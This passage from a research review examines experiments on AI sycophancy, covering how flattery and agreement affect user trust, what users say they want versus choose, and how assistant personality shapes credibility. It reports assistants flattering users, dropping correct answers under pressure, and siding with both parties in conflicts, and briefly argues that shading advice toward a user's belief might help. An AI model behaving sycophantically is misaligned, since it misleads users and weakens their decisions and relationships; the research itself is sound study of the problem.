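If compliments give sycophancy away, an assistant that adapts its opinion to the user's in a sober tone should do better than one that also flatters the user. Sun and Wang (2026) tested this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 Americans talk with GPT-4o about driverless cars, a topic chosen because opinions on it were fairly evenly divided.

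Every version of the assistant began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. The adaptive versions then gave only arguments for the participant's side, while the consistent versions kept presenting pros and cons. One version of each type praised the participant warmly, and the other kept a neutral, professional tone. This 2×2 design compares sycophancy with balanced answers rather than criticism.

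Sun and Wang propose three mechanisms. One is *psychological reactance*, the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pressing them to change their mind. It averaged 2.09 with the adaptive assistants and 2.75 with the consistent ones, so even a balanced answer annoyed some people. Sun and Wang estimate that lower reactance added 0.25 points to *cognitive trust*, the belief that the assistant is expert and reliable.

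Compliments raised *social presence*, the feeling of dealing with somebody rather than something, from 3.56 to 4.10. That increase added an estimated 0.16 points to cognitive trust and 0.27 to *affective trust*, the feeling that the assistant would respond caringly.

*Perceived authenticity* is the impression that the assistant is sincere and isn't pretending in order to please. The effect of adapting on this impression depended on the tone.

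| Average authenticity (1–7) | Neutral tone | Complimentary tone |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the user's opinion | 4.09 | 3.55 |
| Presented both sides | 3.71 | 4.03 |

When the assistant agreed with people in a neutral tone, it seemed sincere. One participant thought it agreed because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". When it also complimented people, its agreement seemed like an act. Twenty-six people who had used that version complained about this, and one compared the assistant to a "yes man". Compliments did not have this effect when the assistant kept presenting both sides instead of agreeing.

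Sun and Wang conclude that adaptation raises trust in a neutral-toned model and lowers it in a complimentary one. But they report average authenticity for the four versions, not average trust, and base their conclusion on a statistical model of how authenticity affects trust. In that model, the effect of adapting on cognitive trust is 0.16 points lower with compliments than without. If we divide this difference in proportion to the differences in authenticity, adapting added about 0.07 points in a neutral tone and subtracted about 0.09 in a complimentary one. Both effects are smaller than the 0.25 points gained from lower reactance. The separate estimates don't add up exactly, but people may well have trusted the complimentary assistant that adapted at least as much overall as the complimentary one that gave both sides.

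It is also unclear how much the tones differed. Participants rated the complimentary assistants 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but it shouldn't be with the margins of error given, so one of the figures may be a misprint. An earlier trial with other participants found a larger gap (5.22 and 4.52).

Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern. In their first experiment, approval raised moral trust by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was machine-like. If the 0.61 in the table is the effect for machine-like replies, as the reported averages suggest, approval in warm replies raised moral trust by about 0.04 points. The result was only just significant, and tone made no clear difference to performance trust, quality ratings or intention to return.

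### An early result in the other direction

In a 2024 experiment by Carro, sycophancy reduced people's trust in a chatbot. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each one, participants guessed, consulted a chatbot, and gave a final answer, though consulting the chatbot was optional after the first question. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with them.

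In the standard group, 47 of 50 people kept using the chatbot and following its answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group. Trust scores rose in the standard group and fell in the sycophantic group, by less than one point on a 5-point scale.

Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question, to show whether people distrusted the chatbot for flattering them or only for being wrong. Among those who never learned the answers, 16 people followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout, but 15 of them still called it unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve said this was because it kept agreeing with them. So people can recognise sycophancy without finding out that the answer is wrong, and can follow an assistant they don't trust.

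However, the sycophancy was heavily exaggerated. Some participants blamed it on the prompt they had been told to enter or on the customised version of ChatGPT, and 38% said they would use language models again under different conditions, such as with the standard version. They seem to have thought the chatbot was a faulty version of a product they already trusted.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people discussed and in what the sycophantic version was competing against.

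| Study | Subject | Alternative to sycophancy | Result for the sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Disapproval | Higher ratings and trust |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | Challenge | More enjoyable, seen as unbiased |
| Bo and colleagues | Faulty programs | Correction in a similar tone | Equal ratings |
| Sun and Wang | Driverless cars | Both sides | More authentic if neutral, less if complimentary |
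| Carro | Factual questions | Standard ChatGPT | Less trust |

The studies probably conflict in large part because they compared sycophantic assistants with different alternatives. Sycophancy did best in the two studies that compared it with an assistant that told people they were wrong, and worst where the alternative was ordinary ChatGPT, which had not been instructed to oppose anybody. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) made both kinds of comparison. Users rated an assistant instructed to put accuracy first below the default version, but rated openly sycophantic assistants no higher than the default. People may dislike criticism more than they like extra flattery.

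Even the default versions of ordinary assistants are somewhat sycophantic and agree with users a good deal. Cheng and colleagues also found it hard to create a neutral adviser, because people often read a neutral reply about their own behaviour as approval.

How much people value an assistant's agreement depends on the subject. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may be glad just to hear that they were right. But a person asking which month Napoleon died in wants the correct answer, and they learn nothing if the chatbot repeats what they know was a guess. On moral and political questions, people usually have reasons for their view, so an assistant that agrees can seem perceptive.

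Being able to check the answer should matter too, but it isn't enough on its own. Most students in *Invisible Saboteurs* didn't notice that one chatbot was misleading them, even though they could measure how well their programs worked after each change. Carro's participants lost trust without learning the correct answers. The results may differ because Carro's chatbot agreed blatantly, while Bo and colleagues built their misleading chatbot to sound like the other one in their study.

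This explanation is after the fact, because no experiment here varied the subject, what sycophancy was compared with and how obvious it was all together. If it is right, sycophancy should gain the most trust when the matter is personal, nobody can settle it, the alternative is criticism, and the assistant doesn't overdo the praise. Dana's question about resigning fits these conditions well.

### Is sycophancy always harmful?

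LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, which separates two kinds of sycophancy. In *numerical* sycophancy, a model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, while *verbal* sycophancy covers flattery, reassurance and tone. The group plans to measure both in leading models, then test how far they shift people's opinions, and finally whether they lead to better or worse decisions. It has not yet published results.

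The argument for verbal sycophancy is that people sometimes take advice better when it is given kindly. The researchers suggest that a nervous new employee might benefit from more reassurance and an experienced manager from less. But reassurance that is deserved and comes with sound advice is warmth, not sycophancy as defined here. The disagreement is about unearned praise and answers that depart from the evidence.

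Even numerical sycophancy could help in principle. Suppose Dana thinks two months of savings is enough, but the evidence supports six. If an assistant recommends six, she is annoyed and gives its advice a weight of only 0.25, so she settles on three months. If it recommends five, which she finds more reasonable, she gives its advice a weight of 0.5 and settles on 3.5 months, which is closer to six. Recommending five gives a better result whenever she gives it a weight above one-third. But the assistant would have to know how she will react, and Dana would believe that the evidence supports five. If she later relied on that figure without hesitation, or passed it on to a friend, the advantage would disappear.

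Some users also want affirmation for its own sake. Noshin and colleagues found that forum users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation and described it as helpful. They argue that designers should not remove sycophancy altogether. Other people on the forum worried that isolated users were the most likely to become dependent on sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, including one that followed Americans for three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately, but over time they found interacting with other people more effortful and less satisfying. A rating collected straight after the conversation would have recorded only the benefit.

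## What people say they want and what they pick

When people describe their ideal AI assistant, they ask for the truth more often than for anything else. Yet in most experiments on sycophancy, people gave higher ratings to the assistant that told them what they wanted to hear. Economists distinguish between *stated preferences*, which people report, and *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from their choices. Economists usually trust choices more, because people can say they value honesty without giving anything up for it.

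The AI assistants people say they want do seem to differ from the ones they pick, though by less than the headline figures suggest. About half the people in one survey asked for truthfulness, and just over half the people in one experiment picked a sycophantic assistant. But these were different people answering different questions, and how many people pick a sycophantic assistant depends heavily on the alternatives.

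### What people ask for

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. The descriptions come from PRISM, an earlier survey that asked people to imagine giving a model its core principles and to write two to five sentences. The respondents came from 75 countries, but all were English-speaking crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks), and the sample barely covers Africa, South America or Asia.

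Almost half of people (49%) requested truthfulness. The next most common requests were friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%).

People meant different things by truthfulness, however. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted information from all sides so they could make up their own minds, and others wanted expert consensus or peer-reviewed claims. A few wanted the truth even where it was unpopular or politically incorrect. These wishes can conflict. Infobot, the news chatbot that gave half its space to climate sceptics, would seem truthful to someone who wants to hear all sides but misleading to someone who wants the expert consensus.

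The most disliked trait was pushing a position on users, which the researchers took to include political bias. While 18% of people objected to it, only 12 out of 1,500 wanted it. Some objected because they wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias but disagreed about its direction, with one person rejecting a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another a "woke/liberal" one. This fits the high approval that balanced answers got in PARETO. But people who dislike being pushed don't necessarily want to be contradicted, and a sycophantic assistant doesn't push them towards views they don't already hold.

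Some people asked for things that a sycophantic assistant would do well. One wanted the AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another thought that "a false compassion would go a long way". Others wanted the truth even if it hurt. Of those who brought up whether an AI should behave like a human, 57% were in favour and 33% were against.

These percentages are rough. The answers averaged 40 words, and the typical respondent spent 13 minutes on a survey of about 20 questions, so the answers show what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention politeness may already find assistants polite enough. Sorting the answers also took judgement, and two people who sorted the same sample agreed only moderately.

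### Who should hear the other side?

The best-known evidence that people want more disagreement from AI is the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, which reports on an international survey of just over 2,000 people. It found that 77.4% agreed that AI systems should offer alternative viewpoints or corrections when users discuss "inaccurate topics", but 37% named validation and understanding as a main benefit of using AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them must have held both views.

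Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* treats the 77.4% as people who wish AI would challenge them more. That reading is generous, because the question was about "users", not the person answering. Almost anyone can agree that people who are wrong should hear the facts, especially when thinking of somebody else.

The same survey also suggests that people apply different standards to themselves. When asked about a friend in a mental health crisis, 30.1% wanted a human to review the friend's conversation and reach out. For a crisis of their own, people leaned towards less invasive options, and 38.9% favoured a simple referral to a hotline. People might similarly want an assistant to correct a relative's ideas about vaccines but be more understanding about their own.

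The question also covers only inaccurate claims. Dana's plan to resign isn't one, so she could agree with the statement and still not want an assistant to argue with her about her job.

The survey shows that people rarely feel that AI challenges their beliefs. Among users, 44.5% said AI had made them more certain of their important beliefs, and 4.8% said it had made them doubt those beliefs. For social media, the figures were 38.5% and 13.9%. These figures are self-reported, though, and a person who had learned something true from an assistant would also report being more certain.

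### Four versions of one model

A better test is to let people use an assistant that puts accuracy first and see how they rate it. Naveed and Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic version affirmed the user first, then raised any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic version had instructions never to say the user was wrong. The baseline had no added instructions about its manner.

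The researchers first ran the four versions through standard tests. In one, each version read pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite points of view. In another, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question, and the researchers recorded how often the model's final answer was correct.

| Version | Told both people in a conflict they were in the right | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
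|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19.4% | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 24.6% | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 40.7% | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 62.7% | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different questions, so scores can only be compared within a column. Without pressure, all four versions did about equally well, so the instructions hardly changed the model's knowledge. Under pressure, the hard-sycophantic version gave up almost all of its correct answers.

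Next, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the assistant on 5-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

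People gave their lowest ratings to the version that was best at sticking to the truth, but extra sycophancy didn't significantly raise respect, satisfaction or trust above the baseline. After statistical adjustments, the hard-sycophantic version scored 0.03 points above the baseline on respect and 0.12 points below it on satisfaction. The study found no sign that adding sycophancy to an ordinary assistant makes people like it more, though with only about 50 people per version, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

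On one set of two-choice questions, the ordinary model chose the answer matching the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. The objective version did so 54.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a model that ignores the user's view.

This study doesn't show that people prefer an inaccurate assistant. The accuracy scores come from factual questions that participants never saw, and the policy questions they discussed have no correct answers, so they couldn't see the objective version get something right that the others got wrong. The objective version did question their opinions, and their confidence in those opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% of discussions with the baseline.

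A separate group of 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on two emails they had written, which the extra criticism could have improved. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average while revising, compared with 9 for the baseline, but their emails improved by about as much as everyone else's. The emails were easy to write, one complaining about the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours, and frank feedback might help more with harder work.

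The low ratings may also reflect the objective version's manner. It was instructed to be respectful, but also to correct people directly and skip unnecessary praise. An assistant can disagree more tactfully. Tech and Social Cohesion describes two experiments in which Hruschka and Appel had 1,035 Americans talk with chatbots that challenged their politics, some bluntly and some while acknowledging their views. People's opinions became less extreme after they talked to a chatbot that acknowledged their position, paraphrased it and asked questions. This finding is about changing minds rather than winning approval, but it suggests that Naveed and Fain tested one of the less appealing ways to be honest.

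### Picking one of three

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 Americans try three assistants before choosing one. Participants described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discussed it with each assistant for three turns. The sycophantic assistant supported the user's views. The neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. The researchers called them Models A, B and C, in an order that varied, so participants could judge them only by the conversations.

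When asked which of the three assistants they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of people picked the sycophantic one. Random picking would have given it 33.3%. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two got 25.0% and 20.4%, but it doesn't show which got which.

People's reasons differed with their choice. Those who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely than everyone else to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging assistant to say it was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice, so thinking its advice was more useful doesn't seem to explain why people chose the sycophantic assistant most often.

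This is the clearest evidence that many people will choose a sycophantic assistant when they can compare it with alternatives. However, a large minority, 227 of the 500 participants, preferred an assistant that did not take their side. Allowing for chance, the true share who prefer sycophancy could be from about 50% to 59%.

The study didn't offer participants an ordinary assistant. The researchers knew that models tend to be sycophantic by default, so to make the neutral assistant, they had GPT-4o write a reply and then used a second pass to remove any language that validated or affirmed the user. The replies were probably less warm than anything participants were used to, and some participants may have picked the sycophantic assistant because it sounded most like ChatGPT.

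### Extra sycophancy in 30 decisions

A larger experiment that did include an ordinary assistant got a different result. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money, or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and, for some tasks, talked to a chatbot before making their final decision. Half of the chatbots were designed to resemble ChatGPT, and the other half had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their initial leaning.

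On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary version raised supported the user's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, all of which gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. About two-thirds of them were less sycophantic than the ordinary version in the experiment.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future task. The researchers told participants that 1% of them would have one of these choices carried out, so each answer had a small chance of taking effect.

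Extra sycophancy slightly lowered the chatbot's ratings, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on 5-point scales. The share of people who chose to keep it also fell by 1.5 percentage points from about 65%, though that difference could be due to chance. The underlying model mattered more. Participants were over 5 percentage points more likely to want to keep a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.2 than one on the older GPT-4o.

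Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already be about as validating as users want, which would explain the results of the other two studies fairly well. Naveed and Fain's objective version and both of the less popular assistants in the three-way choice were less agreeable than an ordinary assistant, and people liked them less for it. When an ordinary assistant was one of the options, a more agreeable version did no better. In the three-way choice, the neutral assistant never disagreed with anyone but still got less than half as many votes as the sycophantic one, so an assistant can lose people without criticising them.

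Nobody has tested this account by offering the same people a full range of assistants, from harsh to fawning, on the same problem.

### Three weeks of personal advice

A choice made after a short conversation can't show how people feel about an assistant after using it for weeks. To study this, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a control group with no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns. The conversations were about things the user might be unwise to do, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do some harm.

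People felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew over the three weeks, although neither assistant retained anything from earlier conversations. They also found the sycophantic assistant more helpful, felt better after talking to it, and were more inclined to act on its advice.

Every week, the researchers asked people how likely they were to turn to their assistant for personal advice, and how likely they were to turn to close friends and family. People still said they were more likely to turn to friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

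The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a small effect (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the assistant. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on a correlation between people's answers to two sets of questions. The researchers had also listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome, so a replication would be useful.

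In a separate experiment with a single conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough.

If these effects are real, users' choices are a less reliable guide to what is good for them. A person choosing between assistants can tell which one makes them feel understood, but can't easily notice that they are a fifth of a point less happy with their friends than they would otherwise have been.

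### Do people misreport what they want?

One explanation for the gap between what people say they want and what they pick is that they misreport what they want. They may say they want the truth because it sounds respectable, or because they don't know their own habits.

Some evidence suggests that people don't know how they use AI. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how people use AI as an authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. They analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their histories. Participants were often unaware that they used AI in this way, and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis.

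That unhappiness makes it harder to dismiss what people say. If they had been hiding a taste for AI guidance, the evidence might have embarrassed them, but it shouldn't have made them dissatisfied with the behaviour itself. A smoker can sincerely want to quit and still light a cigarette. Similarly, people's stated preference about AI guidance may be closer to what they want on reflection.

People can also report their wishes correctly and still pick a sycophantic assistant, because they can't see which one is truthful. Suppose Dana cares nine times as much about truthfulness as about feeling understood. She has no way to check the advice, so she gives the sycophantic and independent assistants 6 out of 7 each for truthfulness. For making her feel understood, she gives them 6 and 4. Their overall scores are then

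- sycophantic: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.0
- independent: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8

Dana picks the sycophantic assistant even though truthfulness makes up 90% of the score. If she knew that this assistant deserved only a 4 for truthfulness, its overall score would fall to 4.2 and she would pick the independent one. Her choice therefore depends on what she can perceive as well as what she values.

Users often can't tell when a model is being sycophantic or getting facts wrong. In experiments on personal conflicts by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants considered the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations that PRISM participants had with AI models. They found factual claims in 12 of the responses, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked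 the option with the most errors. Two cases prove little, but most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author, and few people would catch those without looking them up. One user who knew about Italian comics kept testing the model on them until it made something up.

Some people also reject accurate answers. Another PRISM participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and considered the correct replies propaganda. That person might well have sincerely asked for truthfulness in the survey.

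The three-way choice is harder to explain by participants failing to notice a difference between the assistants, because they could compare all three. Those who picked the sycophantic assistant were less likely to cite objectivity as a reason. They may have thought all three were equally objective, or they may have seen a difference and not cared. To find out, the researchers would have needed every participant to rate all three assistants for objectivity.

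### Facts and personal advice

What people say they want and what they pick may be consistent if people value agreement more on personal matters than on factual ones, as the conflicting experiments on sycophancy suggest. The PRISM question was about principles that would apply to every task, and many respondents seem to have been thinking about getting information. One wanted AI to "act like a much better search engine". In the three-way choice, however, every participant was discussing a situation in their own life.

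Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern. Many of their tasks were about money or had a correct answer, and extra sycophancy made the chatbot slightly less popular. Participants were also keener to consult AI on tasks with a correct answer than on those without one, and less keen to consult it on moral questions.

However, the study of 30 decisions and the three-way choice differ in their comparisons as well as their subjects. The first compared a sycophantic assistant with an ordinary one, and the second compared it with assistants that gave less validation than usual. Either difference could explain the results. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed policy, which is neither a matter of fact nor a personal problem, and they too did not prefer extra sycophancy to the ordinary model.

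In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 228 people describe a personal situation and rate how important different kinds of support were, either from an AI or from someone close to them. People rated emotional support (d = 0.77) and validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) as much less important from an AI than from a person. Practical advice mattered about equally from both. Yet when 391 other people discussed their situations with an assistant, the sycophantic one did better than the neutral one on emotional support and validation, the kinds of help the first group had wanted mainly from people, and no better on practical advice.

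So the participants who chose the sycophantic assistant because it understood them chose it for something that people don't say they want very much from AI. Perhaps they hadn't expected to get it. What people say they want depends partly on what they think an assistant can do, and someone who assumes that software can't be understanding has no reason to ask it to be. This seems more likely to me than that they were lying to the researchers or to themselves.

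PRISM has a similar mismatch. Although about half its respondents asked for truthfulness, most of the 50 conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked were not about facts. People asked for recipes and travel ideas, talked about their feelings, or raised moral and political questions. Truthfulness may have little to do with most of what people ask an assistant, even if it is what they want most in principle.

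### Are three turns enough?

People had only three turns with each assistant and their final choice had no consequences, so the choice may show which assistant makes the best first impression. They had not yet followed an assistant's advice, quarrelled with a friend because of it, or noticed that the assistant agreed with everything they said.

The three-week experiment answers part of this objection, since people continued to rate the sycophantic assistant as more helpful and more understanding over 12 longer conversations. If users were going to tire of constant agreement, some sign of it should have appeared by then. But they couldn't compare their assistant with another or switch to a different one, and most probably had no clear way to learn whether its advice had been good, since three weeks may be too short to find out whether, for example, ending a friendship was a mistake.

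Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations weren't much longer, at about three minutes each, so longer acquaintance can't explain their different result. But their participants used chatbots for six or seven tasks, with versions that varied between tasks. After each conversation, they made a choice that had a small chance of counting.

A simple improvement would be to repeat the three-week experiment with an ordinary assistant among the options and let people switch whenever they liked. This would show whether the 54.6% and the 45.4% stay with their first choice. Someone who picks a challenging assistant after three turns because its advice seems objective may feel differently by the tenth conversation.

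## The personality users see in an assistant

An assistant can make people feel understood just by seeming friendly or attentive, even if it doesn't agree with them. People readily see these qualities in software. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) recounts that his secretary knew how limited the program was, yet wanted to be alone with it to continue her conversation.

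Companies now design their assistants' personalities, and researchers have tested which ones people trust. Competence and care seem to matter most, and friendliness helps a little. Strengthening every trait at once tends either not to help or to put people off. Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate, though researchers disagree about how much of the lost accuracy comes from the warmth.

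### Three things called personality

Most of these studies use the *Big Five*, a set of traits on which psychologists score people from low to high:

- openness (curiosity and creativity)
- conscientiousness (organisation and diligence)
- extraversion (sociability and energy)
- agreeableness (cooperation and warmth)
- neuroticism (anxiety and distress), the opposite of emotional stability

An assistant's "personality" can mean the traits its prompt requests, the traits it reports in a questionnaire, or the traits users perceive.

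The personality traits an assistant reports on a questionnaire closely match the ones it was prompted to have. Rahman and Desai wrote prompts that set each of five traits to low, medium or high, and gave GPT-4o a 20-item questionnaire under all 243 combinations. Its scores fell in the intended range for 1,122 of 1,215 trait settings (92%), and every miss involved a medium setting.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, created 500 chatbots with different personalities. The chatbots' questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with the impressions of people who had interacted with them. The answers also poorly predicted how good people found the interaction, and people's impressions depended partly on the task.

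A model whose prompt calls it talkative can agree that it is the life of the party by applying the prompt to the question, but someone using it to plan a holiday sees only how it writes about hotels. *The Personality Illusion* reports that giving a model a persona changes its description of itself as intended, but has little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. Models may also describe themselves too favourably. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that their answers become more socially desirable when they can infer that someone is evaluating them.

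Some psychologists are more optimistic about questionnaires. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a scientifically validated framework for measuring and influencing the personalities of 18 models. A questionnaire can give consistent scores that change with prompting and still fail to predict what users perceive, so a study of what users like should ask them what personality they saw.

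### Credible traits

In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) showed 190 people screenshots of a chatbot answering three questions: what to see in Iceland, how to make garlic lemon spaghetti, and what happens in the film *Song of the Sea*. GPT-4 had rewritten the answers to sound like a person high or low in one personality trait. Each participant saw three versions for a single trait (high, low and unmodified), each answering a different question, and rated how credible the information was from 1 to 7.

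| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |

Every difference except the one for openness was statistically significant.

Conscientiousness had by far the largest effect, but the conscientious answers were also better. They averaged 208 words, compared with 141 for the careless ones, and added exact measurements, cooking times and reminders to book tours. The careless chatbot said to boil the spaghetti "till it's not crunchy". Anyone would have good reason to trust the conscientious chatbot's recipe more, whatever they thought of its personality.

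The effects of agreeableness and neuroticism look more like responses to tone. The agreeable chatbot admired the film's use of Irish mythology, while the disagreeable one dismissed it. The neurotic chatbot worried at each step of the recipe and kept adding "okay?" or "right?", which probably made it seem unsure of its facts.

An outgoing chatbot was less credible, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This result is less certain than the others because, when they predicted credibility from the traits participants perceived, the effect of extraversion was small and narrowly missed statistical significance. Conscientiousness was still the strongest predictor.

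Prompting a chatbot to show a trait also didn't always produce it. Participants rated the chatbot prompted to be low in neuroticism as more neurotic than the unmodified one.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

People judge one another largely by warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge chatbots the same way. The 115 participants (average age 21) had more than 2,000 interactions with a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0.

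For 58 participants, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. For the other 57, they varied two kinds of empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what someone feels, and *affective empathy* is sharing the feeling. With Dana, a chatbot could show cognitive empathy by recognising that she feels ignored at work, and affective empathy by saying that her story makes it angry too. Each participant used all nine of their group's combinations.

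The table shows how far ratings rose above those for the minimal level, in points on a 7-point scale.

| Trait | Trust: medium | Trust: maximal | Human-likeness: medium | Human-likeness: maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.97 | +2.31 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Warmth | +0.54 | +0.60 | +1.02 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.53 | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | no clear effect | no clear effect | +0.46 | +0.49 |

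Competence raised trust about four times as much as warmth did, while warmth did the most to make the chatbot seem human. Affective empathy also made it seem more human, but didn't make people trust it more. So making an assistant more human-like doesn't necessarily increase people's trust in it.

The fourfold difference probably doesn't apply to commercial assistants. The least competent chatbot was designed to perform badly, and participants used it alongside much better versions. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and Claude is comparing two competent assistants, and warmth could easily matter more to that choice.

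Warmth also seemed to increase trust about as much when the chatbot was incompetent as when it was competent. A friendly manner can therefore make people trust an assistant more than the quality of its answers justifies.

Kadambi and colleagues say in their summary that personal topics such as relationship advice amplified these effects, but the evidence for this is weak. The topic explained little of the variation in ratings, and no difference between any two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

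### When more personality is worse

Most of these gains came between the minimal and medium levels. Maximal warmth raised trust by only 0.06 points over medium warmth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rahman and Desai's experiment suggests that adding still more warmth can do harm.

The researchers had 150 Americans spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with GPT-4o. Fifty people used a version with all the Big Five personality traits set to low, 50 used a medium version and 50 used a high one. The researchers replaced neuroticism with emotional stability, so the high version was calm as well as outgoing, curious, diligent and kind.

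| Average rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |

The medium version got the best average on all six measures, including likeability, which the table omits, and beat the low version significantly on each. It beat the high version significantly only on intelligence and likeability, although according to the paper's abstract it significantly outperformed both extremes. The drop in trust from 5.79 for the medium version to 5.52 for the high version may be due to chance. If a gap of that size is real, a study with 50 people per version would miss it about three times in four.

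Participants' comments help explain the high version's trouble. One called it exhausting and compared it to a "teenage cheerleader". In an example from Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits*, all three versions answered a question about cultural activities in Manhattan by suggesting a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art, but the high version first exclaimed that Manhattan was "like a cultural playground!" Desai's explanation is that "nobody likes a try-hard". People may doubt the sincerity of such enthusiasm, as they did when an assistant both adopted their opinion and complimented them. Enthusiasm about every museum also doesn't help anyone decide which one to visit.

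The low version is harder to interpret. Rahman and Desai describe it as expressing little personality, and some participants did find it flat. But low scores on Big Five traits also describe a personality, and someone who scores low on all of these traits is uncooperative, disorganised and anxious as well as quiet. The medium version may have done better than the low one because it was more pleasant rather than because it had more personality.

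The study changed all five traits together, so we also can't tell which one was excessive in the high version. The credibility experiment suggests that an assistant that is very conscientious and agreeable but only moderately outgoing might do better than all three versions.

Rahman and Desai think companies have pushed agreeableness and openness too far, because GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models score close to the maximum on both. They may be right, but those scores come from questionnaires, which are a weak guide to the personality users see.

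### Is similarity attractive?

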